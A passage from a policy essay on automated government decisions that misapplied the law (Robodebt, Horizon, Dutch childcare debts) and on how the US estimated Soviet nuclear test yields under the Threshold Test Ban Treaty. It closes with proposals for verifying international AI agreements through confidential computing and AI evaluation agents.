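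This evidence comes from six mixed teams of students in a laboratory, and it does not give a reliable error rate. Where the statute is vague, the researchers also had to do some interpretation of their own to decide that a tool was too strict. Still, the result casts doubt on the view that a lawyer's presence is sufficient.

### From experiments to deployed systems

None of these programs decided a real case, so the experiments cannot provide a false-alarm rate or a wrong-report share for any agency's software. An agency may have months to build a system, staff to test it, and public complaints that expose mistakes, but its statutes are longer and they change.

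Escher and colleagues argue that real projects often resemble their experiment, with short deadlines and developers who are not trained in both fields. They add that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals in order to bid lower. They also cite an error in Colorado's benefits software, which asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no statute or administrative guidance.

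The experiments also leave out the causes of Robodebt, the largest failure described so far. Robodebt averaged people's income because officials went ahead despite legal doubts, not because a programmer misread the Social Security Act. Coders given only the Act and a list of fortnightly earnings would have had no reason to average anything. Encoding errors are therefore an additional source of wrong findings, and an agency that removed all of them could still run an unlawful scheme.

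### If a language model writes the code

An agency could ask a language model to write the program. A model given only the text of the speed limit would still have to choose how to count offences, and might choose differently if the request were worded differently. The code would at least give lawyers something to read, unlike the benefits system that, according to its agency, had taught itself the eligibility rules.

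It would also make experiments like these cheap to repeat. Instead of recruiting 52 programmers, an agency could have several models encode a rule many times, run all the versions on the same invented cases, and send its lawyers every case in which the results differed. The lawyers would soon learn from the ten seconds of driving above that nobody had defined what counts as an offence.

Cases in which every version agreed would still need checking, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, as most of Escher and colleagues' teams did when they encoded the law too strictly. To find such mistakes, a lawyer would have to work out some of the answers without seeing the models' results.

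## A treaty precedent: estimating the yield of Soviet nuclear tests

The programmers in those experiments had the facts, but treaty inspectors may have to estimate the decisive fact from thousands of kilometres away, as the United States did for more than a decade with the yields of Soviet nuclear tests.

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapons tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A member of one delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the number to their leaders. Van der Vink and Paine write in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but his Secretary of Defense insisted on at least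 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits, so they think the United States chose 150 mainly to protect its weapons programme.

Both governments said they would observe the limit from 31 March 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. Neither could visit the other's tests, so each relied on seismic waves. Under the treaty, the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Some American senators opposed ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately, so the United States did not get the data that would have improved its measurements.

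### From a seismic wave to a yield

The method is set out in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by an agency that advised Congress on technical questions. An underground explosion sends compression waves, called P waves, through the Earth. At each distant station, seismologists measure the largest swing in the first few seconds of the recording (A, in nanometres) and the duration of one cycle (T, in seconds). The magnitude is

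m = log₁₀(A/T) + B,

where B corrects for distance. Stations disagree about the same explosion, typically with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units, and corrections for the ground under each station reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.15. The seismologists then average the results.

To convert the magnitude into a yield, they use a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The American government used tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara, and kept its constants secret. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version for large explosions in Nevada:

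log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95.

In the formula for Nevada, a magnitude of 5.7 corresponds to a yield of 150 kilotons, and each tenfold increase in yield adds 0.8 to the magnitude. Anyone who applies the formula elsewhere assumes that the ground is like Nevada's. Robodebt was similarly based on the assumption that people earned the same amount every fortnight, and anyone estimating a data centre's computing from its power use would have to assume a particular kind of chip.

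### Why Soviet explosions looked too large

The rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits them well, so an explosion there produces a larger magnitude than an identical one in Nevada. Seismologists call the difference the magnitude bias, and most estimates for Semipalatinsk fall between 0.35 and 0.45.

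That sounds small, but the scale is logarithmic. A 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 5.70 in Nevada and, with a bias of 0.35, a magnitude of 6.05 at Semipalatinsk. The Nevada formula converts 6.05 into about 410 kilotons. In general, an uncorrected bias multiplies the estimate by

10^(bias/0.8),

which is 2.7 for a bias of 0.35. If the magnitude rose by only 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, the multiplier would be 2.9 and the same test would appear to be about 440 kilotons.

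The United States had already seen this error in one of its own tests. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. On the published slope, that implies a bias of about 0.46.

Seismologists also found ways to estimate the bias at Semipalatinsk without knowing the yield of any Soviet test. One used Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that yields calculated from P waves with the Nevada formula were three to four times those calculated from Rayleigh waves. A bias of 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk. Another method used the travel times of P waves, because the hot rock that weakens them also slows them, and it also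 gave 0.45. A third, based on the frequencies in the waves, gave 0.35.

Rayleigh waves can also mislead, because an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock and so distort them. Some seismologists thought this had spoiled the Soviet readings, but Evernden and Marsh say that experts had generally dropped the objection by 1987. Evernden was defending his own result, since he had helped to demonstrate the bias in 1971. But arrival times do not depend on the strength of the Rayleigh waves, so the agreement between the two methods is good evidence for the bias.

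According to Evernden and Marsh, the government accepted in 1977 that a bias existed but applied a correction of only 0.2, and never explained why. The table gives the apparent yield, in kilotons, of a 150-kiloton Soviet test, calculated from the published formula.

| Correction applied | If the true bias is 0.35 | If the true bias is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 410 | 550 |
| 0.2 | 230 | 310 |
| 0.35 | 150 | 200 |
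| 0.45 | 110 | 150 |

With a correction of 0.2, a Soviet test at the limit would look like a serious breach. But too large a correction would hide real breaches. If the true bias were 0.35 and the United States corrected for 0.45, a 200-kiloton test would appear to be at the 150-kiloton limit. An official who feared Soviet cheating therefore had some reason to raise the correction slowly. Even so, government-supported panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction over the following decade, and the government raised it several times.

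### The charge, and the case for it

In December 1985 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union "has likely violated provisions of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty", and he repeated the statement in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. In the same passage he accused the Soviet Union of violating other arms agreements, without the word "likely". Evernden and Marsh blame the small correction for the charge about testing. The Office of Technology Assessment presumed that officials had weighed every source of intelligence, although it cited a Defense Intelligence Agency panel that considered seismic evidence the most reliable.

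Suspicion was reasonable. The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk were around 5.8 for about two years after the limit took effect, then rose to 6.2. Geology cannot explain the rise, because it would inflate the magnitudes of early and late tests equally. By the published formula, the later tests were about three times as powerful as the earlier ones.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, which takes a conservative, sceptical position, adds that most of the apparent breaches came from the Shagan River area of the site. It also objects to the timing of the 1977 correction, which made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons appear compliant and, in its account, let the Carter administration avoid confronting the Soviet Union.

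The LONGSHOT result weakens the objection about timing, because it was already twelve years old in 1977. With a bias of 0.35, a test that appears to be 300 kilotons is really about 110, well within the limit. A local bias would produce a cluster of high readings in one area, but so would cheating at the site where the Soviet Union did its largest tests.

The rise in magnitudes shows that the Soviet Union tested larger weapons after 1978, but not that they exceeded 150 kilotons. Assuming a bias of 0.45, the estimated yield of the largest tests rose from about 55 kilotons to about 175. Before 1976 the Soviet Union conducted its biggest underground tests on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and it may later have moved its more powerful permitted tests to Kazakhstan.

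The 175-kiloton average that Evernden and Marsh calculated for five large explosions is still a problem for the defence. The standard deviation of that average was 5 to 10 kilotons if all five had the same yield. They thought that the tests might have been slightly over the limit, that the true bias might be higher still, or that local rock might have affected the readings. They expected the last explanation to prove right, and argued that the Soviet Union would gain nothing technically by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

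The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, whose figures the Office of Technology Assessment printed, estimated the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. They used a bias of only 0.35, with which the Evernden and Marsh formula gives 230 kilotons for a magnitude of 6.2. The two teams therefore seem to have used different magnitudes or formulas as well as different biases, so agreeing on the bias alone would not have settled the yields.

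The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, also doubted the charge. Its director told Congress in 1985 that there was no evidence of cheating. In February 1987 Milo Nordyke, who led its treaty verification work, testified that the Soviet Union seemed to be observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Livermore had little institutional reason to favour the Soviet side, so its judgment carries more weight than that of seismologists who had campaigned for a larger correction.

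The administration nevertheless repeated the charge in March 1987, when its report described "a number of tests" as a likely violation. It seems to have revised its correction by then. In May 1986, the geophysicist Paul Richards had mentioned a recent change in the government's position to a House subcommittee, although censors removed some of his words.

### When an estimate above 150 is a violation

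Even after correcting properly for bias, seismologists cannot treat every estimate above 150 kilotons as a breach. The remaining errors are random, so about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear larger. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a method with a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate 95 times in 100. It calculated that if a country conducted 20 tests at the limit, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one appeared to be 225 kilotons or more.

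Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number came out above the limit. The American government knew its own yields and said it had kept to the treaty. If it had, the method had wrongly put about ten American tests over the limit.

The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict a new weapon's yield exactly. Either side could still ask for consultations. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. A program that reported a violation whenever an estimate exceeded 150 kilotons would therefore misapply the treaty, even if every estimate were exact.

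The Office of Technology Assessment suggested allowing a margin above the limit, as police do with speeding drivers. By that standard, the United States should conclude that a violation had probably occurred only when a test's estimated yield reached about 180 to 190 kilotons.

Some officials misread the uncertainty in the other direction. Robert Barker of the Defense Department told senators in early 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". This made it sound as if the Soviet Union could easily test at twice the limit. In fact, fewer than one in 40 tests of 300 kilotons would be measured at 150 or less, and the chance of this happening in two such tests out of two would be about one in 1,600.

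Those odds apply only to random errors. If the United States used too large a bias correction, it would underestimate every Soviet test by the same proportion, and a government that knew this could exploit it repeatedly. Extra stations and tests reduce random errors but not an error in the bias correction. To fix that error, the United States needed to know the yield of an explosion at the Soviet site.

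Officials also came to demand more accuracy. In 1974 they had accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two, which equals about 2.5 under the stricter definition used later. By 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for an on-site method it was then promoting. Van der Vink and Paine argue that ratification was delayed for so long mainly by a dispute over whether to restrict testing at all. President Carter had set the treaty aside to seek a complete ban, and the Reagan administration opposed further restrictions. Both men took part in the argument, as Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted less testing. Still, their account explains why officials could publicly doubt the measurements for years without ratifying the treaty that would have brought them better data.

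### How the Soviet Union could answer

The Soviet Union had no court or tribunal in which to contest the finding. The United States, its accuser, made the measurements, chose the correction and decided what counted as a likely violation. Soviet scientists could not check the calculation line by line because the American constants were classified. Participants in Idaho's care programme faced the same difficulty when the state called its formula a trade secret.

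Unlike those participants, or an Australian without old payslips, the Soviet Union had the decisive evidence, because it knew the yields of its own tests. But the yields were military secrets, and a government suspected of cheating could not clear itself by announcing them. Many American experts doubted the value of even the data that the treaty required both sides to exchange, because the treaty gave neither side a way to verify the yields.

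The Soviet Union had unintentionally supplied some evidence by publishing P-wave arrival times in its seismological bulletins for decades. These included times from a station at Semipalatinsk, and Evernden used the published data to estimate the bias. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, to let scientists from both countries run seismic stations near each other's test sites.

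In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that both countries calibrate their test sites. It invited American scientists to measure a Soviet test with their own instruments, and asked to measure one in Nevada in return. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the offer was evidence of compliance, because a known yield at Semipalatinsk would let the Americans recalculate the yield of every earlier test there. A government that had violated the treaty would be taking a large risk. The inference is persuasive but not conclusive, since geology varies within a site and one calibration may be valid only near the explosion.

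### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

For on-site measurement, the Reagan administration favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up and short-circuits it, and equipment on the surface records how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the technicians can calculate the yield from the speed and the properties of the nearby rock. The method does not depend on the temperature of the rock far below.

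In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured one explosion at the other's site in this way, and seismologists recorded the waves from the same explosions. The United States then had both a magnitude and an independent measurement of the yield for the Semipalatinsk test. The Soviet Union also disclosed the yields of five earlier tests.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) credits on-site calibration, better knowledge of Soviet geology and new analytical methods with lowering American estimates of the yields of both current and past Soviet tests. The committee ruled out any major violation. It could not decide whether the Soviet Union had fully complied or had committed a few slight breaches, which would still be far from repeated tests at twice the limit. It doubted that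 slight breaches would have had a military purpose.

The committee also thought the government's inability to tell whether the Soviet Union had complied was reason enough to have negotiated the stricter protocol that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev had signed in June 1990. The protocol allowed each country to take shock-wave measurements and use seismic stations inside the other's territory for tests above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site for tests above 35 kilotons.

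The lower thresholds were meant to make deception harder. Exploding a bomb in a large cavity weakens its seismic waves, so a country could use a cavity to disguise a test's yield. To avoid inspectors, it would now have to make a 300-kiloton test look like 35 kilotons instead of 150. The committee estimated that a suitable cavity would take years to build in secret and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Soviet inspectors could use their visits to spy on American weapons work, so the protocol let the host country escort inspectors and examine their equipment.

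The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990, and the treaty was ratified on 11 December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American inspectors never used their new rights at a Soviet test.

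## What the cases share, and which safeguards caught the errors

The Soviet Union could invite its accuser to measure a test, which no welfare recipient or subpostmaster could do. The table lists every case in which somebody acted on the results, so it leaves out the encoding experiments.

| Case | Legal test | What officials or software checked | Who had to prove what | Duration | Who exposed it | Remedy |
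|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income earned in each fortnight | Annual income averaged over fortnights | In law, the agency; in practice, recipients | 2015–2019 | Tribunal members, then lawyers in a test case | Refunds, cancelled debts, two settlements |
| Australian benefit cancellations | No reasonable excuse, and cancellation appropriate | Excuse only | Jobseekers had to show an excuse | April 2022 to July 2024 | Outside lawyers advising on another matter | Pause, then review of each case |
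| Income apportionment | Income earned in each fortnight | Payslip total spread evenly over its days | The agency had to prove the debt | At least 1991–2020 | A senator questioning officials | Retrospective law and fixed payments |
| Dutch childcare debts | Proof of costs; effect of a small gap disputed | Proof of the whole year's costs | Parents | Court approval 2011–2019 | Rotterdam judges, National Ombudsman | New reading of the law, compensation |
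| Dutch risk model | No discriminatory use of personal data | Risk score that used nationality | Selected applicants had to document their claims | 2013–2019 | Data protection authority | Model scrapped, fine |
| Michigan | Intentional misrepresentation | Missing or suspicious questionnaire answers | Claimants had to reply within 10 or 14 days | October 2013 to August 2015 | Claimants' lawyers, staff, federal inspectors | Review of findings, many reversals |
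| UK Child Benefit | Residence in the UK | Departure with no recorded return | Families had a month to prove residence | August to October 2025 | Journalists | Restored payments, new procedure |
| Arkansas home care | Care group under the state's formula | A miscoded version of the formula | Recipients had to show an error | From January 2016 | The formula's inventor, at a trial that October | Restored hours, better notices |
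| Idaho home care | Budget that met a person's needs | Formula built from faulty records | Participants had to show a risk to "health and safety" | July 2011 to March 2016 | Recipients' lawyers, after court-ordered disclosure | Court-ordered redesign |
| Horizon | Real loss through a manager's carelessness or error | Shortfall on a screen | In law, the Post Office; in practice, managers | About 1999–2019 | 555 claimants in a civil case | Settlement, quashed convictions |
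| Soviet nuclear tests | Yield above 150 kilotons, slight breaches excused | Seismic magnitude with too small a correction | No agreed rule; only the Soviet Union knew the yields | 1970s to late 1980s | Seismologists, then joint measurements | Lower estimates, 1990 protocol |

### What recurs, and where the pattern breaks

In most of these cases the accuser had better evidence than it used, or could have obtained it. Centrelink could have asked employers for payroll records, HMRC had payroll data on its own computers, and the Post Office's contractor kept a log of faults. Apportionment is an exception because many payslips never showed the days worked. The Soviet tests are another, since the United States could not get the decisive data without Soviet cooperation.

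Errors generally ended sooner when the people affected could recognise them. HMRC's suspensions lasted about three months because thousands of families knew that they lived in Britain. Apportionment lasted about thirty years, and few recipients could tell how Centrelink had divided their pay. Visibility alone did not end Robodebt, which ran for almost three years after newspapers first reported false debts.

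Outsiders exposed nearly all of these errors, usually after a court had forced disclosure or a journalist had collected complaints. Michigan's staff came closest to catching one from the inside. Official watchdogs had mixed results. The Australian Ombudsman relied on what officials told him, and one official concealed legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the Robodebt referrals. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the commission's inspector found that decision flawed because of the commissioner's conflict of interest.

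The Dutch debts came from officials' strict reading of a vague statute, which judges approved, rather than from a computer misapplying the law. A parent with a €500 gap would have owed €9,000 even if clerks had done the sums on paper. The Soviet case is an exception for a different reason, because nobody could fine the Soviet Union or cut off its income while it argued, and it could offer access to its test site. Even so, the argument lasted more than ten years.

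### Did automation cause the errors or multiply them?

Automation caused the errors in Arkansas, where a nurse would not have overlooked diabetes in this way, and in Horizon, where bugs created false shortfalls. It also caused the unlawful Australian cancellations, where officials who knew about the new discretion would have had to use it. In Robodebt, averaging was older than the software, but automation multiplied averaging by making each review cheap. Michigan falls in between, because staff who followed the same decision trees reached the same conclusions.

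Software can repeat one error across every case, but it doesn't necessarily make more mistakes on average than human officers do. Suppose 100 officers each decide 1,000 cases a year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misreading a rule in a way that spoils all of their decisions. On average, five officers will misread the rule and spoil 5,000 decisions. Now suppose one program decides all 100,000 cases, and its author has the same 5 per cent chance of misreading the rule. The average is still 5,000 spoiled decisions, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000.

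The officers' mistakes are also easier to notice, because two claimants with the same facts get different answers and one of them complains, whereas a program gives everybody the same wrong answer. An office manual does too, which is probably how apportionment survived for so long. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation.

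There is still a good case for automating. It is cheap. Hartzog and colleagues describe a security robot that could scan 1,500 number plates a minute for $6.25 an hour, less than the American minimum wage. Automation can also be more consistent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which defendants' race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. A program can be biased too, but an investigator can check for bias by running it again with one fact changed, which is impossible with a judge.

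Mistakes in software can also be easier to trace and repair. Australian officials could identify the 964 people whose benefits the computer had cancelled and review each case. But this depends on what records the agency keeps. Michigan could only estimate what share of its fraud findings had been automatic, and the Dutch agency can no longer explain why its model chose a particular family. Citron recommended in *Technological Due Process* that systems keep an audit trail recording the rules behind each decision. To reconstruct a decision, an agency also needs the data and program version it used.

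### Courts that accepted a crude rule

A crude calculation can be lawful if the lawmaker chose it. Two English cases tested how crude it may be. Both concerned Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people, which a computer recalculates each month from the pay that employers report to HMRC.

Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers were paid monthly. When payday fell on a weekend or public holiday, their employers paid early, so two salaries could land in one assessment period and none in the next. Parents could earn a set amount before their benefit fell, and they lost the use of that allowance in a period with no salary. Johnson lost about £500 a year this way. Under the invented rule used earlier, someone who earns $400 in each of two periods gets $450 in benefit each time, or $900 in total. If both salaries arrive in the first period, that person gets $250 and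 then $600, or $850 in total.

In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal agreed with the government that the computer had applied the regulations correctly. But it held that refusing to make an exception for this group was irrational, which is very hard to prove in English law. The government amended the regulations later that year.

Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage for her age and was paid every four weeks. The government caps the total benefits of households that earn too little. In 2019–20 the threshold was £569 a month, which is 16 hours a week at £8.21 an hour, multiplied by 52 and divided by 12. Four weeks' pay came to £525, so she fell short in every month except the one with two paydays. A colleague who worked the same hours but was paid monthly would have escaped the cap all year. The High Court ruled this irrational, but the Court of Appeal reversed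 that ruling in *Pantellerisco* (2021), accepting that ministers could rationally prefer a simple monthly test suited to automatic calculation.

It is hard to see why Johnson deserved an exception and Pantellerisco did not. The difference is probably that Johnson's problem was a narrow accident of the calendar with a narrow fix, while Pantellerisco asked the court to change how the threshold treated a common pay cycle.

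In both cases the program matched the regulations, so a judge applying them by hand would have reached the same figure. Robodebt's annual averaging had no regulation behind it. If Parliament had openly legislated for it, Deanna Amato would have had a much harder case. Writing a proxy into law at least forces ministers to defend it in public, but that didn't help Pantellerisco.

### Whether human reviewers correct machines

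Many rules on government algorithms rely on a person to catch mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He thinks the rules also do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. He proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of review works before they start using a system.

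Green had tested the question himself in 2019, when he and Yiling Chen asked people to judge defendants from case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Later accounts disagree about whether the score made people more accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it did not, while *Man and machine* reports that it did, but that people who saw the score still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Both report racial disparities in how people used the score.

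*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendation was among the least accurate. That made the monitors a poor safeguard, since they were there to catch those recommendations.

Several studies in *Man and machine* found that real judges frequently override algorithmic advice, and one found a group of judges who did better than the algorithm. Those judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked, while others who had the same information did not.

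The evidence has large gaps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of it comes from artificial tasks and that much of the rest is theory. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend also differs from checking whether someone was in Vienna for five days, which an enforcement officer can often look up.

Review worked when staff looked up fresh evidence and had the power to act on it. In HMRC's pilot, payroll checks removed about one match in eight before anyone received a letter. Checking payslips cut one Robodebt demand by more than four fifths. In Michigan, officers who followed the program's decision tree contributed only a name to the decision.

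Reviewers also need time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that requiring a person to approve every decision gives the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping at high volumes. Centrelink sent 20,000 letters a week. If each case had taken an hour to review, it would have needed more than 500 full-time officers, which would have used up much of the saving.

Agencies therefore tend to send reviewers only some cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, although its small experiment did not test the reviewers. If a system refers only the cases it scores as uncertain, nobody will look at its errors in the other cases. The Arkansas program, for example, did not mark its diabetes errors as uncertain.

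An agency can test its reviewers by mixing findings it knows to be false into the ones they check. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

### Testing on past cases

Before launch, an agency can test a program on closed files in which an officer has already established the facts. Centrelink had thousands of these, because its officers had collected payroll records for years. It could have given the program only the annual totals from those files and compared the resulting debts with the real ones. This would have taken a few weeks and exposed the averaging problem.

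A larger test can rule out a smaller error rate. If a program makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that it errs in no more than about 1 per cent of cases, because a program with a 1 per cent error rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An error rate of 1 per cent in the 866,857 reviews planned for Robodebt would still have affected about 8,700 people.

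Past decisions can contain the same mistake as the program. A program that used apportionment would have passed a test against old Centrelink files, and one that applied the all-or-nothing rule would have passed a test against Dutch case law as it stood in 2015. Some of the correct answers used in a test must therefore come from a lawyer who works from the statute. Files that officers chose as suspicious will not show how the program treats honest people, so the sample should also include people picked at random, as HMRC's pilot did. HMRC then launched a different procedure from the one it had tested, which should have triggered a new test. The program behind the Australian cancellations should also have been tested again when the law changed, even though it stayed the same.

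### Published code

Citron also wanted agencies to release their source code so that outsiders could compare it with the law. France's tax authority published its income tax program in 2016 but withheld part of the code needed to run it, so outsiders could not reproduce a tax bill from the published code. Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko rebuilt the system in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) and checked their version against the authority's private test cases.

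Merigoux and Protzenko also worked on Catala, a programming language for statutes. Lawyers usually write a general rule and then its exceptions, and Catala lets coders do the same. The exceptions override the rule, so coders don't have to rank them separately, as Witt and colleagues' coders did. Coders place each piece of code beside the passage it encodes, so a lawyer can check the two together. When the team encoded French family benefits this way, it found a bug in the official implementation.

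That is one success with one benefit, and it depended on specialists willing to do the work. Publication helps most when the fault is in the rule as written. Anybody reading Robodebt's rules would have seen the division by 26, and somebody who knew the care formula could have spotted that Arkansas's version omitted diabetes. Families would have learned less from HMRC's matching rule, because the fault was in the airline data. Agencies also worry that cheats will study the code. Where that worry is genuine, they could show the code to independent experts, or to the accused under a protective order like the one the Idaho judge suggested.

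### Waiting before imposing the penalty

An agency can also wait to act on a finding until someone has confirmed it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments, because a recipient cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

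HMRC's figures allow a rough version of that calculation. Child Benefit for two children is about £195 a month at 2026–27 rates. If all 9,300 families that HMRC found ineligible had two children, paying them for one more month would have cost about £1.8 million, compared with HMRC's estimated savings of £60 million. On the same assumption, stopping payments at once took about £2.8 million a month from the 14,400 eligible families. HMRC repaid them, but repayment does not make up for everything a family loses if it misses rent while waiting.

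The case for waiting for confirmation is even stronger when the agency is claiming an old debt, since a few months hardly change its chance of recovering the money. It is weaker when somebody is about to move money out of reach. Waiting also achieves nothing if the agency only sends another letter that goes unanswered, as would have happened in Michigan.

### General laws on automated decisions

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The Robodebt royal commission recommended one in 2023, and the government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government later told the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework. In September 2026 the department was still consulting.

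That month the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would make agencies tell people when they had automated a decision, let officials override the computer, and create a public register under the Ombudsman. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) says that at least 23 agencies automate decisions, but only four disclose this on their websites. The government is unlikely to support the bill, and the legislation tracker OPAX lists no vote on it in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). According to OPAX's machine-written summary, the bill would also generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgments. That ban would have covered the 964 cancellations. A ban on unlawful automation would have added little in Robodebt, where averaging was already unlawful and officials hid the advice that it was. A register,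 however, might have exposed the method years earlier.

Some narrower rules already exist or will soon. The drafting office tells departments that a computer needs express authority from Parliament to make an administrative decision. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include details of automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). Those details may show that a computer was involved but not how it did the calculation.

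In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that contain suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a permission to make such decisions under certain conditions. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would abandon a prohibition that has limited exceptions.

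The member states resisted, and an April 2026 compromise, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition. It clarified only that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would hardly affect benefit agencies, which rely on statutes rather than contracts. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations will follow, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

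Article 22 is weak because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Dutch staff decided the cases that the risk model selected, and HMRC told its auditors that its staff had also made its decisions. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, Article 22 may still apply when an official merely follows a program's result. But it would not have helped a Dutch parent whose debt came from a human reading of the Childcare Act.

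## AI inspectors for treaties: how the same failures could arise

Article 22 protects individuals, so a state or company that an AI system accused of breaking a treaty would have only the protections that negotiators had written into that treaty. No treaty appears to give AI this role yet, so we can assess only proposals.

### What the proposals involve

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a government could check another country's large AI projects, those that use thousands of specialised chips for several months. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and has not been peer reviewed. One possible treaty rule would require developers to test whether a powerful new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing it widely.

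The inspected party would first declare its data centres, what it had run in them, and the models, data and code involved. The inspector would then check that the declared work happened and obeyed the rules. It would also look for undeclared work in the known data centres and for hidden data centres.

Much of this material is secret. A rival that copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have the model. Under the proposals, the tests therefore run where the inspector cannot see the data. One method is Confidential Computing, a security feature in some chips. Each side supplies encrypted data, the hardware decrypts it only for a program that both sides can read in advance, and a digital signature confirms that the result came from that program. Another method is a computer cluster, guarded by both sides, that takes in large amounts of data and releases very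 little, or only a yes or no in the strictest version.

Baker and colleagues compare three ways of running the tests. A fixed program does only what its programmers foresaw. A human auditor can follow up something odd, but will remember the secrets afterwards. An AI agent could also invent new tests during the inspection, and its operators could then erase its memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that rival governments could build such an "evaluations bot" together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a data centre on neutral ground where automated checks run first and human assessors can examine whatever looks wrong. The assessors would send out only a yes or a no for each judgment. In extreme cases they might have to live and work for years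 at a site with no outside network connection.

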